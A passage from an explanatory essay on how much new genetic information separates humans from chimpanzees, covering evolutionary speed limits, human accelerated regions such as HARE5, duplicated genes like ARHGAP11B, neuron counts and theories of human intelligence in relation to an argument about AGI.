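Worden calls the model absurd because it adds up the effects of separate bits. He points out that one failed enzyme stops a whole chain of chemical reactions, so fitness is at least a product and not a sum. This alone is not enough to defend his limit, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. As long as no factor is zero, ranking organisms by the product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms. His better objection is that the parts of a brain have to fit together. Nerve cells of one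 type must connect to a second type and avoid a third, and a change that helps one brain may harm another.

Worden also gives an example in which an innovation needs 40 bits and gives 20 per cent more offspring. It evolves in ten steps of four bits, each giving 2 per cent more offspring. A step takes about 130 generations to spread from one animal in sixteen to half the population, so the whole innovation takes about 1,300 generations, at 0.03 bits a generation. Worden can think of no way for sex to speed this up, but even if no single step gets faster, ten unrelated innovations can spread at the same time in different parts of the genome, and recombination will bring them together in the same descendants. The rate is then 0.3 bits a generation, and with a hundred innovations it would be 3.

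Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They compare where evolution ends up under selection with where it would have ended up without it:

$$D = \sum_u \psi(u)\log_2\frac{\psi(u)}{\varphi(u)}$$

Here $\psi(u)$ is the probability of outcome $u$ with selection, and $\varphi(u)$ is its probability without selection. If selection fixes $n$ letters of DNA exactly, each of which chance would get right one time in four, $D$ is $2n$ bits. They show that $D$ can grow by at most $kN\langle C\rangle$ per generation, where $N$ is now the population size, $k$ is 2 if selection acts on both parents, and $\langle C\rangle$ is the average variation in fitness, measured in bits. Kimura's and Worden's limits are lower by a factor of $N$.

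The gap arises because strong selection is wasteful. A new mutation in one of $N$ organisms has a $1/N$ chance of taking over by luck. If only its carrier reproduces, it takes over in a single generation, which adds $\log_2 N$ bits to the genome and uses $\log_2 N$ bits of selection. Most of that selection just makes the mutation spread faster, which doesn't change the final genome. Weak selection makes the mutation only slightly more likely to take over, but it can add as many as $N$ bits for each bit of selection used.

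With 10,000 breeding individuals and a fitness variation of 0.03 bits, the formula allows up to 600 bits a generation. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that evolution has sustained that rate, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

| Source of the rate | Rate | Total since the split |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane | 1 replacement per 300 generations | 730–830 replacements (about 2.5 kilobytes) |
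| Worden, brain only | 0.1 bits a generation | about 3 kilobytes |
| Kimura, all traits | 1 bit a generation | 28–31 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues, hypothetical case | 600 bits a generation | 17–19 megabytes |
| MacKay | 10,000 bits a generation | 275–310 megabytes |

Which row applies probably depends on the kind of change. Thousands of variants can each make a brain slightly larger, and their effects roughly add up, so selection can work on all of them together. An engineer might replace them all with one number for brain size, however many bits they take up in the genome. The low limits are more believable for a new circuit whose parts only work together, which is closer to what Worden has in mind. So if human intelligence depends on a new mechanism, that mechanism may well be small.

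### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

Selection also has to protect the information already in a genome, which limits how much information the whole genome can hold rather than how much the difference from chimpanzees can hold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, tried to calculate this limit in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). Copying errors change about one letter in 100 million per generation. He assumed that removing one harmful mutation takes one death, and that mammals can sustain about one bit of selection per generation. On those assumptions, selection can protect at most 100 million letters, or 25 megabytes. The similarity to the 24-megabyte raw count is a coincidence. He told a commenter that the brain's core learning algorithms must fit into the same 25 megabytes.

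Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the limit, but the limit did not appear. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of information a population can maintain grows with the inverse square of the mutation rate. At a rate of one error in 100 million, a population could maintain far more information than the human genome's 3 billion letters hold. The original calculation wrongly assumed that each death removes only one mutation. Organisms with the largest number of harmful mutations are the most likely to die, so one death can remove many. Yudkowsky added the correction to his post and advised readers not to cite the calculation, though he still thought that a rate of about one bit per generation agreed with the observed pace of evolution.

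In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different problem. If chance writes most of a program and a programmer chooses only $K$ of its bits, the finished program may still depend on all of its bits, so describing it may take more than $K$ bits. He later accepted that this objection missed Yudkowsky's main argument, which was about copying errors, but it does apply to the kilobyte estimates above. A partial answer is that an engineer can use any program that works. If one random program in $2^K$ works, an engineer can specify a working program by its position in a fixed list of random programs, which takes about $K$ bits, though finding that position could take $2^K$ trials.

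### The functional and adaptive shares

Aaronson also noted that biologists can test Yudkowsky's limit, which implies that no organism should have more than 25 megabytes of functional DNA. Humans seem to have more. Hledík and colleagues put the share of the human genome under detectable selection at less than 15 per cent, citing a 2014 study by Rands and others whose figure is 8.2 per cent. Even 8.2 per cent is about 250 million letters, or 62 megabytes at two bits a letter, which is two and a half times Yudkowsky's maximum. The real information content is probably lower, because many different sequences could do the same job. Hledík and colleagues add that the rest of the genome could hold a good deal of information, spread thinly over sites where selection is too weak to detect.

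If the human lineage's 17.5 million substitutions were spread evenly across the genome, about 1.4 million would lie in the 8.2 per cent of the genome under selection. The real number should be smaller, because selection removes many of the changes there. Listing 1.4 million substitutions takes about 2.5 megabytes, a thousand times as much as listing the replacements that Haldane's rate allows.

It is much harder to tell how many of these changes were adaptive, meaning that they spread because they improved fitness, since a slightly useful change leaves nearly the same traces as a useless one. But the speed limits imply a maximum. Haldane's rate would allow at most about one in 1,800 of the 1.4 million changes to be adaptive. A limit of one bit a generation would allow some 17,000 to 19,000, or a little over 1 per cent, because a new mutation that is certain to take over a population of 10,000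 represents about 13 bits. If 10 per cent of the changes were adaptive, both limits would have to be wrong.

Relative to the genomic average, genes active in the brain seem to have evolved more slowly in humans than in chimpanzees or Old World monkeys, according to a study described in UChicago Medicine's *Complexity constrains evolution of human brain genes*. Earlier reports had claimed the opposite. A slow average does not exclude a few important changes, but it fits badly with the idea that selection changed the brain's genes extensively.

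### Luck and old parts

A limit on selection does not cover useful changes that spread by luck. Such changes have to be small, because each extra bit of design halves the chance of getting it by luck. Worden uses this argument to reject a proposal by Johan Bolhuis, Noam Chomsky and others that grammar depends on one mental operation, which arose in a single event less than 200,000 years ago. He calculates that if the operation needed 24 bits of new design, a breeding population of about 10,000 had one chance in 2,000 of producing it.

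But Worden counts only one generation. In 100,000 years such a population would have some 40 million births, and if each is a fresh try, a change with a one-in-17-million chance should occur two or three times. Luck can therefore plausibly supply three bytes (24 bits), but not three kilobytes. Worden remarks that fewer than 24 bits would be remarkably little new design for something so important. But Deutsch expects general intelligence to need very little new design, so the small amount is hardly a reason to rule the idea out.

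The limits also leave out genetic material that already existed. Haldane's total depends on how common the better version of a gene is at the start. If a tenth of the population already has it, the deaths come to 2.3 times the population instead of 9.2, so a change of circumstances that makes an old variant useful can alter a species with relatively few deaths. Gene duplication helps too. In Yudkowsky's example, a duplicated gene mutates until the two copies do different jobs, which produces a second working protein faster than selection could have built it from nothing.

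Worden accepts that evolution can exceed his limit for a while by reusing old parts. If a single gene switched off eye development in moles but left the other eye-building genes intact, a descendant living above ground could regain complete eyes within a few generations, far faster than by evolving them one bit at a time. The new genetic change would be tiny, as in the spark-plug problem.

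## What do the human-specific changes do in the brain?

The mole's eyes are a thought experiment, but biologists have spent fifty years looking for real cases in which a small change to DNA has a large effect on the body. In *Evolution at two levels in humans and chimpanzees*, King and Wilson (1975) gave them a reason to look by showing that human and chimpanzee proteins are almost identical. They concluded that the main differences between the species must come from mutations in the DNA that controls genes.

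Memorial University's course notes *Apes and Humans are 99% similar* (2012) go through King and Wilson's figures. Humans and chimpanzees differed in only 19 (0.7 per cent) of the 2,633 amino acids that make up 13 proteins with known sequences. An indirect test of the proteins from 44 genes, which compared how they moved through a gel in an electric field, gave a difference of 0.8 per cent. For DNA, King and Wilson estimated a difference of 1.1 per cent from the temperature at which paired human and chimpanzee strands separate.

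The inference from these figures to gene regulation was partly a judgement, because nobody knew how many amino acid changes it would take to turn an ape into a human. Mekel-Bobrov and Lahn report that the average protein differs by only two amino acids. But people have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, so that makes about 40,000 changes, and a single one can matter. King and Wilson's view gained better support later, when biologists worked out how cells control their genes.

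### How one letter can affect one tissue

A nerve cell and a liver cell have the same genes but use different ones. Much of the difference comes from proteins called transcription factors, which attach to short patterns of DNA letters and make the cell copy a nearby gene into RNA more or less often. An enhancer is a stretch of regulatory DNA that contains several of these patterns. It can affect a gene many thousands of letters away because DNA can fold and bring the two together.

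An enhancer works only in cells that contain the right transcription factors. Changing one letter of a pattern can make a factor attach more firmly, more loosely or not at all. The cell then makes more or less of the gene's product, or starts making it earlier or later. Genes that work in several tissues often have separate enhancers for them, so a mutation in one enhancer can leave the other tissues unaffected. A change to the protein itself is present everywhere the body uses that protein.

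Carroll (2005), in *Evolution at Two Levels*, illustrates this with the stickleback, a small fish. Some stickleback populations have greatly reduced pelvic fins. The gene *Pitx1* helps build these fins and several other body parts, and its protein is identical in fish with full and reduced fins. But the fish with reduced fins do not switch the gene on in the tissue where the pelvic fins would grow. Carroll concludes that mutations in one regulatory element turned the gene off only there. A mutation that broke the protein would have damaged the other body parts too.

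Studies of several vertebrates suggest that more than 80 per cent of adaptive changes lie in regulatory DNA, according to *Genomic approaches for understanding the evolution of the human brain*, a 2026 review by Song, Greenberg and colleagues. One reason to expect this, given in *Human evolution*, a 2017 review, is that regulatory regions contain far more letters than protein-coding genes do, so mutations hit them more often.

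### Human accelerated regions

Biologists cannot tell what regulatory DNA does from its sequence alone, so they look for important changes by comparing species. A human accelerated region (HAR) is a stretch of DNA that is nearly the same in other animals, such as mice, dogs and chimpanzees, but quite different in humans. The similarity among the other animals suggests that the sequence does something useful, because selection has probably been removing mutations there. Since the human sequence is different, its function may have changed in humans.

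About 3,000 HARs are known, averaging about 260 letters in length, according to *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development*. About 96 per cent lie outside protein-coding DNA, and almost half may be enhancers. The count depends heavily on the method. Song and colleagues cite one search that compared humans with 240 other mammals and found 312 HARs, and another that used more primate genomes and found 1,674.

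Fast change is also weaker evidence of adaptation than it seems, because a region can change quickly when it has lost its function or when there is a bias in how cells repair DNA during recombination. Some HARs also have little to do with the brain. HAR2, for example, seems to affect limb development, and Song and colleagues report that DNA variants linked to the skeletal proportions of upright walking cluster near HARs.

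The fastest-changing region, HAR1, is part of two overlapping genes rather than an enhancer. Cells copy these genes into RNA but don't use it to make a protein. One of the genes is active in the foetal human cortex, in cells that also make reelin, a protein that helps migrating neurons find their layer. This made HAR1 an exciting candidate when researchers found it in 2006, but *A Systematic Review of the Human Accelerated Regions in Schizophrenia* still lists the functions of both genes as unknown.

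Biologists know much more about an enhancer called HARE5. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* describes how a team led by Debra Silver at Duke University found it by comparing nearly 2,700 HARs with maps of likely enhancers in developing brain cells. HARE5 controls *Frizzled8*, the gene for a receptor for Wnt signals. Among other things, these signals help determine whether stem cells in the growing brain keep dividing.

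In 2015 the team added *Frizzled8* to mouse embryos under the control of the human or chimpanzee version of HARE5. With the human version, neural stem cells divided every 9 hours instead of the usual 12, according to National Geographic. By the end of pregnancy, embryos with the human version had brains 12 per cent larger than those with the chimpanzee version, according to Duke Today's *Evolving a Bigger Brain With Human DNA* (2015).

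That figure was probably too high. A gene added in this way can land almost anywhere in the mouse's genome, and its surroundings affect how strongly cells use it. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*, a 2021 review, notes that the experiment did not control for this. In a 2025 follow-up from Silver's laboratory, *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis*, Liu, Mosti and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing the mouse's own HARE5 with the human one. The brains of these mice were 6.5 per cent larger than those of ordinary mice, according to The Debrief.

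Most neurons of the cortex descend from radial glia, stem cells near the inner surface of the embryo's brain. Liu and colleagues found that with the human HARE5, these cells first made more copies of themselves and later produced more neurons. The finished cortex was larger and contained more excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire. Activity in different regions of the cortex also became more independent.

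Referees questioned the size of these effects. According to the *Peer Review File* (2025), the first version of the paper reported a cortex about 6 per cent larger, with 12.5 to 21.9 per cent more neurons. One referee put the increase in brain size at 2 or 3 per cent and called it "extremely mild". The same referee noticed that the neuron figures were percentages of all cells instead of counts, so a shortage of other cells could have produced them, and suspected that the more independent regions might simply have lost connections. Another referee wanted the team to measure the cortex relative to the size of the mouse. These comments were about a draft. The published paper still reports a larger cortex and more neurons, but the effect is much smaller than the one reported in the 2015 mice.

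Liu and colleagues also traced the effect to four human-specific letters in HARE5, each of which alone makes the enhancer more active. The team edited these letters in human and chimpanzee cells and grew some of the cells into organoids, small balls of tissue that imitate part of a developing brain. The human letters made the stem cells multiply more. Specifying all four letters takes only about 70 bits if they lie within a thousand or so letters of one another. The HARE5 results show that a few letters can be enough to alter how a brain grows, although King and Wilson had suspected that rearranged chromosomes mattered more than single changed letters. SciTechDaily quotes Silver calling the changes she saw "subtle" and says she regards them as one piece of a larger puzzle.

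Other HARs have similar effects. The human version of HAR1984 gave chimpanzee organoids more stem cells and neurons, while the chimpanzee version reduced both in human organoids. Mice with the human version had a thicker cortex with a few folds, though a mouse's cortex is normally smooth. *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution* cites HAR1984 and HARE5 as examples of altered regulation, but predicts that many other changes in regulatory DNA have effects too small to detect easily in experiments.

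HARs can also affect neurons after they have formed. *Comparative characterization of human accelerated regions in neurons* (2025) compared the human and chimpanzee versions of 20 HARs in neurons grown from stem cells. The human neurons grew several neurites, the thin extensions that connect neurons to one another, while the chimpanzee neurons grew only one each. When the team edited human HARs into the chimpanzee neurons, those neurons grew many more neurites, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Study Reveals How Evolving DNA Powers Human Brain Development* (2025). But neurites in a dish do not form the circuits of a brain, so it is unclear what the extra ones would do in a living chimpanzee.

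Researchers can test thousands of sequences at once with a reporter assay. They attach each sequence to a gene with its own short tag, put them all into cells and measure how much RNA carries each tag. Katherine Pollard's group used this method in 2023 to compare human and chimpanzee HARs in cells that give rise to neurons. In many HARs, some of the human changes raised the enhancer's activity and others lowered it, so they partly cancelled out. Counting the changed letters in those HARs overstates how much the enhancer's function has changed.

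Even a full list of these changes would be short. If each of the 3,000 HARs had four human-specific letters, as HARE5 does, the list would have 12,000 changes. Recording the place and the new letter takes about 21 bits per change, so the whole list would take up about 31 kilobytes. HAR1 has far more than four human-specific letters, so the true total could be several times larger, but it would still be a small part of the 24 megabytes of change on the human lineage.

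HARs cannot account for all the human-specific changes in function, because the method only finds sequences that already had a conserved function in other animals. Song and colleagues say that 95 per cent of the human genome is not conserved in this way, and that new functions probably arose there as well. One search of the whole genome for the regions that changed fastest in humans found 1,596, many of them near genes for brain development. Researchers can use the sequences of these regions to decide where to look, but they still need to test each region experimentally to learn what it does.

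### Deleted DNA

Humans have also lost DNA that other mammals kept. The first search for such deletions found 583 according to Song and colleagues, but 510 according to Suntsova and Buzdin. Nearly all of them were outside protein-coding DNA. One deletion removed an enhancer of the gene for the androgen receptor, which responds to male sex hormones. This seems to be why men lack the sensory whiskers and penile spines of many other mammals.

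Another deletion removed an enhancer of *GADD45G*, a gene that restrains cell growth. The enhancer was active in a part of the embryo's forebrain where neurons form, so losing it may have allowed some brain regions to grow larger. That would fit the idea that removing a restraint can produce an improvement. But the evidence is mainly about where the enhancer is active, and nobody has shown that its loss enlarged the human brain.

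Suntsova and Buzdin report that about 340 conserved stretches of DNA are missing from the chimpanzee genome, and that they tend to lie near genes for synapses, the junctions between neurons, and for receptors of glutamate, the brain's main excitatory signal. The human deletions also tend to lie near genes for neurons. This is a weak clue to human intelligence if the chimpanzee deletions show much the same pattern, although writers on human evolution often cite it as one.

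Better genomes have since revealed many smaller deletions. In 2023 James Xue and colleagues searched for DNA conserved in other mammals but lost in humans, and found 10,032 deletions of no more than 30 letters. In reporter assays in several cell types, about 800 of them changed how strongly the sequence drives a gene. Most of the others had no clear effect in those cells, though they might in cells the team did not test. A list of all 10,032, with their places and lengths, would take up about 31 kilobytes, roughly as much as the HARs.

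### Duplicated genes

Song and colleagues count about 100 gene duplications in humans. In about 10 of these, cells use the new gene, everyone examined so far has it, and no common mutation cuts its protein short. Soto (2025), in *Human-specific gene expansions contribute to brain evolution*, used a complete human genome and found many more candidates: 213 gene families specific to humans, and 362 gene copies that were active in the brain and present in every modern human genome tested. A gene can be active in the brain without having an important job there, so the number that matter could be much lower than 362.

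The gene *SRGAP2* affects dendritic spines, the small bumps on a neuron that receive most of its excitatory signals. Its protein helps spines mature and limits their number. Humans also have *SRGAP2C*, an incomplete copy of the gene whose protein binds to the original protein and blocks it. In the developing mouse cortex, *SRGAP2C* makes neurons grow more spines and mature more slowly. Suntsova and Buzdin suggest that it did the same in human evolution. Slower maturation could give experience more time to shape a neuron's connections, but the mouse experiments don't show that this makes anyone more intelligent.

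*NOTCH2NL* is a set of partial copies of *NOTCH2*, a gene for a receptor that helps stem cells remain stem cells. The copies strengthen the receptor's signal, so some stem cells divide for longer before they turn into neurons. This produces fewer neurons at first but more in the end, because the pool of stem cells has grown.

*ARHGAP11B* is the clearest example of a single DNA letter changing what a human gene does. It began about 5 million years ago as a partial copy of *ARHGAP11A* and probably did much the same job at first. Later, a C in the copy became a G. Before a cell makes a protein, it cuts some stretches out of the gene's RNA and splices the rest together. The new G created an extra splice site, so the cell now cuts out 55 more letters.

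Cells read RNA three letters at a time, and 55 is not a multiple of three, so the letters after the cut are grouped differently and specify different amino acids. The protein loses the working part it inherited from *ARHGAP11A* and gains a tail of 47 amino acids that the original lacks. Describing the gene's duplication and the changed letter would take little more than 100 bits, leaving aside the copy's other mutations.

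Wieland Huttner's group in Dresden put the gene into mouse embryos in 2015. It increased the number of basal progenitors, cells that divide to produce neurons, and in about half of the embryos the smooth cortex began to fold. A version of the gene without the changed letter did not increase the number of progenitors. In ferrets, whose cortex normally has folds, the group found more progenitors and more neurons in the upper layers, which connect different parts of the cortex.

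In 2020 Huttner's group and colleagues in Japan reported putting the human gene *ARHGAP11B* into marmosets, small monkeys with a nearly smooth cortex. The foetuses with the gene had a larger, more folded cortex and more upper-layer neurons. The researchers ended the pregnancies before birth for ethical reasons, so nobody knows whether the animals would have been cleverer, or even healthy. The experiment is still the best evidence that one human gene can enlarge a primate's cortex, because a monkey's brain develops much more like ours than a mouse's does.

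### Changed proteins and their disputes

Although King and Wilson stressed regulation, the most famous candidate is a difference of two amino acids between the human and chimpanzee versions of the FOXP2 protein. Its gene, *FOXP2*, became known as a "language gene" after geneticists found a broken copy in a British family in which many people had severe difficulty with speech. In 2002 researchers reported signs of a recent selective sweep, in which a useful variant spreads so fast that it carries the neighbouring DNA with it. They dated the sweep to the last 200,000 years, which seemed to fit a late origin of language.

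That evidence has not held up. Neanderthals had both amino acids too, so the changes are older than the supposed sweep. In 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson, Brenna Henn and colleagues could not confirm the sweep in a larger and more diverse sample of people. They attributed the original result largely to the small number of Africans in the first sample. Selection may still have favored something else near the gene. Song and colleagues note that living people have no detectable Neanderthal DNA in a large region around *FOXP2*, which would make sense if the modern human version of that region was better for its carriers. But the region contains many genes, so the missing Neanderthal DNA doesn't show that *FOXP2* was the reason.

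Mice with the two human amino acids make different ultrasonic calls from ordinary mice. Another gene, *NOVA1*, makes a protein that affects how neurons splice the RNA of many other genes. This protein differs by one amino acid between modern humans and other animals. Neanderthals and Denisovans, another extinct group of humans, had the older version. In 2025 Robert Darnell's group at Rockefeller University gave mice the modern human version, and their calls changed too, both in pups separated from their mothers and in males courting females. These experiments show that the amino acids can affect vocal behaviour. Whether they helped people to speak is much less certain, since mice don't learn words.

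*TKTL1* is more controversial. Its protein typically differs by one amino acid between modern humans and Neanderthals. Huttner's group reported in 2022 that the modern version produced more of one kind of stem cell, and therefore more neurons, in mouse and ferret brains. Critics replied in 2023 that some people alive today carry the Neanderthal version. If they think and speak normally, as they seem to, the modern version can't be necessary for human intelligence. The original team defended its results. The modern version could still make a small difference on average, but that is a far weaker claim than the headlines about *TKTL1* suggested.

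*NOVA1* and *TKTL1* also changed too late to explain much of the difference from chimpanzees. Neanderthals made complex tools and controlled fire without the modern version of either gene. If one of these changes gave humans general intelligence, then Neanderthals lacked it.

### Gene activity in human and ape brains

Testing changes one at a time is slow, so biologists can also measure gene expression across the whole brain to see how much all the changes together have altered it. A 2023 study led by the Allen Institute for Brain Science did this for one region of the temporal cortex, measuring RNA in individual cells from humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, macaques and marmosets. Nearly all the cell types were present in all five species, though in somewhat different proportions. Only a few hundred genes had a pattern of activity unique to humans.

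The largest differences between the species were in supporting cells, namely astrocytes, which help maintain synapses, and microglia, the brain's immune cells. Neurons had changed less. If human intelligence needed a new type of neuron, it should have appeared in a survey like this, unless it is very rare or lies in another part of the brain. But cells of the same type can connect differently, and RNA measurements don't show which cells are connected.

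Regulatory DNA seems to follow a similar pattern outside the brain. *Extensive Evolutionary Changes in Regulatory Element Activity during Human Origins* mapped active regulatory sites in one cell type from humans, chimpanzees and macaques. Most sites were active in all three species, but several hundred had appeared or disappeared on the human and chimpanzee lineages. The new sites tended to be near genes whose activity had changed.

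It is hard to tell how many mutations changed the expression of a few hundred genes. There may be only a few, since one altered transcription factor can affect hundreds of genes, or there may be more mutations than genes, since several can act on the same gene. Some of the differences in expression may come from how people and captive apes live, and others may be harmless drift. Song and colleagues think most human-specific changes in gene expression probably have little or no effect.

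Some changes that look useful for human thought are also found in other apes. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex*, a 2022 review, describes a small deletion in enhancers of *CBLN2*, a gene that promotes synapse formation. Mice with the human version of one enhancer have more synapses in the prefrontal cortex, the region people most associate with planning. But chimpanzees and bonobos have the same deletion, which could easily have looked unique to humans in a study that compared only humans and mice.

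### Larger brains and cleverer animals

Very few of these experiments have measured anything like thinking. One that did involved HAR123, which acts as an enhancer during brain development. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* reports that mice without HAR123 had a defect in cognitive flexibility, the ability to change one's behaviour when the rules change. This shows that mice need the enhancer for normal cognitive flexibility, but it doesn't show that the human version makes an animal more flexible than the chimpanzee version would.

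Adding *ARHGAP11B* to mice gives slightly more direct evidence. In 2021 Huttner's group reported that mice with the gene kept their larger cortex into adulthood and did better than ordinary mice when they had to learn that a reward had moved. So a single gene improved learning, but ordinary mice can do the task too, which means the gene improved an ability they already had.

Song and colleagues describe a rare variant found in people with autism. It lies in a region called HAR426 and probably changes the activity of *CUX1*, a gene whose mutations can cause severe developmental disorders. Such cases suggest that some of the human-specific regions affect cognition in people as well as mice. But the spark-plug problem applies here too. A car stops when any of a great many parts fails, and a mutation that impairs thinking can lie in a part that every mammal has as easily as in one that only humans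 have.

The changes biologists understand best affect how many neurons form, how long they take to mature and how many synapses they make. These processes also occur in chimpanzee brains. No experiment has found a change that gives an animal general intelligence or adds a new kind of computation to the cortex, but such a change would be hard to find with present methods. An organoid has no behaviour to test, a mouse may lack the rest of the brain that the change needs, and the obvious experiment, raising a chimpanzee with the human variants, would be unethical. Song and colleagues warn that even when a brain feature clearly differs between humans and other species, it is hard to know whether it causes the difference in behaviour.

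## Is human intelligence a larger ape brain, a new mechanism or a product of culture?

Several of the best-understood human-specific genetic changes enlarge the cortex, so people may be cleverer than chimpanzees simply because they have more brain of the same kind. Some psychologists think instead that human brains have a mechanism that ape brains lack. Others think people owe most of their advantage to what they learn from one another. These views differ on how much of the cause is in DNA and what that DNA would have to contain.

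### More neurons

Nielsen's figure of 100 billion neurons is a round number that nobody had properly measured. In 2005 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a practical way to count brain cells. They turned brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei, counted the nuclei in samples and used a chemical marker to identify which came from neurons. Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) gives an average of 86 billion neurons for the human brain, and about as many other cells.

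Her group then counted neurons in more than 30 species and found that brain mass $M$ grows with the number of neurons $N$ at different rates in different groups of mammals:

$$M \propto N^{\alpha}$$

Brain mass scales with the number of neurons raised to an exponent $\alpha$, which is about 1.5 in rodents and about 1 in primates. With ten times as many neurons, a rodent's brain is about 35 times as heavy, but a primate's is only 10 or 11 times as heavy. A rodent with a brain the size of ours would have only about 12 billion neurons.

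The human brain has about as many neurons as the primate scaling rule predicts for a brain of 1.5 kilograms. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human ratio of cortical neurons to neurons in the rest of the brain is not the highest among primates. Herculano-Houzel uses the same rule to predict 28 billion neurons for a chimpanzee and 33 billion for a gorilla. She estimates from skull sizes that *Homo erectus* had 62 billion, and that Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* had 76 to 90 billion. So if intelligence depends on the number of neurons, Neanderthals should have been about as intelligent as we are.

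On these figures, a human has 3.1 times as many neurons as a chimpanzee. If each extra round of division doubles the embryo's pool of neural stem cells, 1.6 extra rounds would be enough to produce the difference. An instruction for these cells to stop dividing a little later takes very few bits.

The human neuron count is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the figure of 86 billion comes from four men's brains, a sample that only narrows the true average to between 73 and 99 billion. Another group used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and got 67 billion. Nobody knows why the results differ. Brain weight is not an obvious explanation, because one woman's 1,014-gram brain had 72 billion neurons and another's 1,386-gram brain had 62 billion. Even the lower average is more than twice the number predicted for chimpanzees, so humans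 very probably do have more neurons, but "three times as many" is a rough estimate.

Herculano-Houzel had predicted that humans have more neurons than any other animal, but elephants have more. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion in an African elephant. Of these, 251 billion are in the cerebellum, perhaps because of the elephant's special needs in sensation and movement, which leaves about 6 billion for the rest of its brain. The three studies compared in *The uniqueness of the human brain* give averages of 10 to 21 billion for the human cortex alone. In *The human advantage* (2016), Herculano-Houzel argues that humans lead in the number of cortical neurons. This is a sensible revision, but she made it after her original prediction had failed.

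Researchers also disagree about whether one part of the cortex grew more than the rest. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites old figures by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann that put the prefrontal cortex at nearly 30 per cent of the neocortex in humans and 17 per cent in chimpanzees. But a study by Herculano-Houzel's group, reported in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016), found that the human prefrontal cortex had not gained a larger share of the neurons. Both could be right, because a region can take up more space without having more cells, for instance if its neurons have more connections.

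### How more of the same could produce something new

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that a genetic increase in information capacity alone is enough to account for language, logic, complex tools and the other things that only people have. By information capacity they mean how much information the mind's systems can store and pass to one another in a given time. Their account explains how a chimpanzee with three times as many neurons could gain new abilities as well as think faster.

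Their argument depends on how much a learner can hold in mind at once. Nobody can see the repetition in ABAB after only AB or ABA. More generally, a rule is useful to a learner only if it is shorter than the thing it describes. Very short strings usually have no such rule, so the learner might as well memorise them. Cantlon and Piantadosi compared every possible short sequence with the shortest program that produces it, and found that rules begin to pay off only at around four or five items. Below that, even an ideal learner would memorise everything and generalise nothing. (The exact threshold depends on which operations the programming language has built in.)

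Apes seem to learn more slowly than humans and hold less in mind. In one test, an animal gets food for picking the odd one out of three objects. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to reach 90 per cent correct and monkeys needed 3,508. Children aged three to five needed 203, and six-year-olds needed 96. In the card game of finding matching pairs, chimpanzees and macaques can keep track of fewer than four cards, while people can keep track of twelve. But the gap is sometimes small. In a test with numerals flashed briefly on a screen, chimpanzees with a year's practice scored within the human range for five numerals. For six, they scored 65 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for humans.

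Cantlon and Piantadosi find the same limit in language. Researchers taught a child and a bonobo to use a keyboard of symbols and to understand spoken English. Over nine months, the average length of the child's utterances grew from 1.91 to 3.19 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. Yet the bonobo could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water", so it understood that word order matters. It had trouble with sentences like "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which are no harder grammatically but contain more things to remember.

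These results fit a difference in capacity, but they don't exclude a new mechanism. A brain with a special mechanism for forming rules would also learn the odd-one-out task faster. The children could also already talk, and knowing the word "different" helps with this task. Cantlon and Piantadosi are also vague about when capacity becomes sufficient. They put the ability to relate four items at age 11 in one passage and between ages three and five in another.

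Their appeal to computer science is less convincing. They cite a theorem about computers whose memory grows more slowly than $\log\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the input. Such computers can recognise only simple patterns, those that need a fixed amount of memory however long the input gets. Ability increases suddenly once memory growth reaches that threshold. But the theorem is about how memory grows as inputs get longer without limit. Human and chimpanzee brains both have a fixed size, so strictly speaking both are below the threshold.

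They also disagree with Herculano-Houzel, attributing the greater capacity to denser packing of neurons in the cortex. She finds that human neurons have the density expected of a primate and that only their total number is remarkable. They admit that capacity is difficult to measure directly and that experiments have yet to show that it causes the differences between species.

If human intelligence is a matter of scale, the DNA difference between humans and chimpanzees contains a setting and no new algorithm. Chimpanzees would already have the algorithm, and the DNA for it would be in the part of the genome they share with us. Cantlon and Piantadosi note that crows match monkeys on many tasks. The ancestors of birds and mammals separated so long ago that the method of learning must either be extremely old or have evolved twice. Either way, the human–chimpanzee difference doesn't show how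 much DNA the method requires. The difference argument would then fail at step 4. Someone who had already built an artificial chimpanzee might only need to make it bigger, but Deutsch's single missing idea would not be in the human-specific DNA.

### Relations between relations

A new mechanism would fit Deutsch's view much better. In the Oxford Martin School version of his essay, he says that a program lacking even one mental ability characteristic of people would not count as an AGI, but he doesn't explain how the mechanism works. In *Darwin’s mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) offer a testable proposal.

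Penn and colleagues accept that many animals notice relations they can perceive, such as two shapes looking alike, but think that only people reason about relations between relations. For example, a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although birds don't look like dogs and nests don't look like doghouses. Even preschool children understand this analogy. In the researchers' view, the same ability lets people think about hidden causes such as gravity or another person's beliefs. That is close to what Deutsch means by creating explanations.

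Baboons, apes and pigeons have all passed tests that seem to require this ability. In a typical one, the animal sees a pair of identical pictures, AA, and has to choose BB over CD. If it sees two different pictures, EF, it has to choose GH over JJ. But it could succeed without any concept of sameness, just by judging how varied each display is. One measure of variety is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

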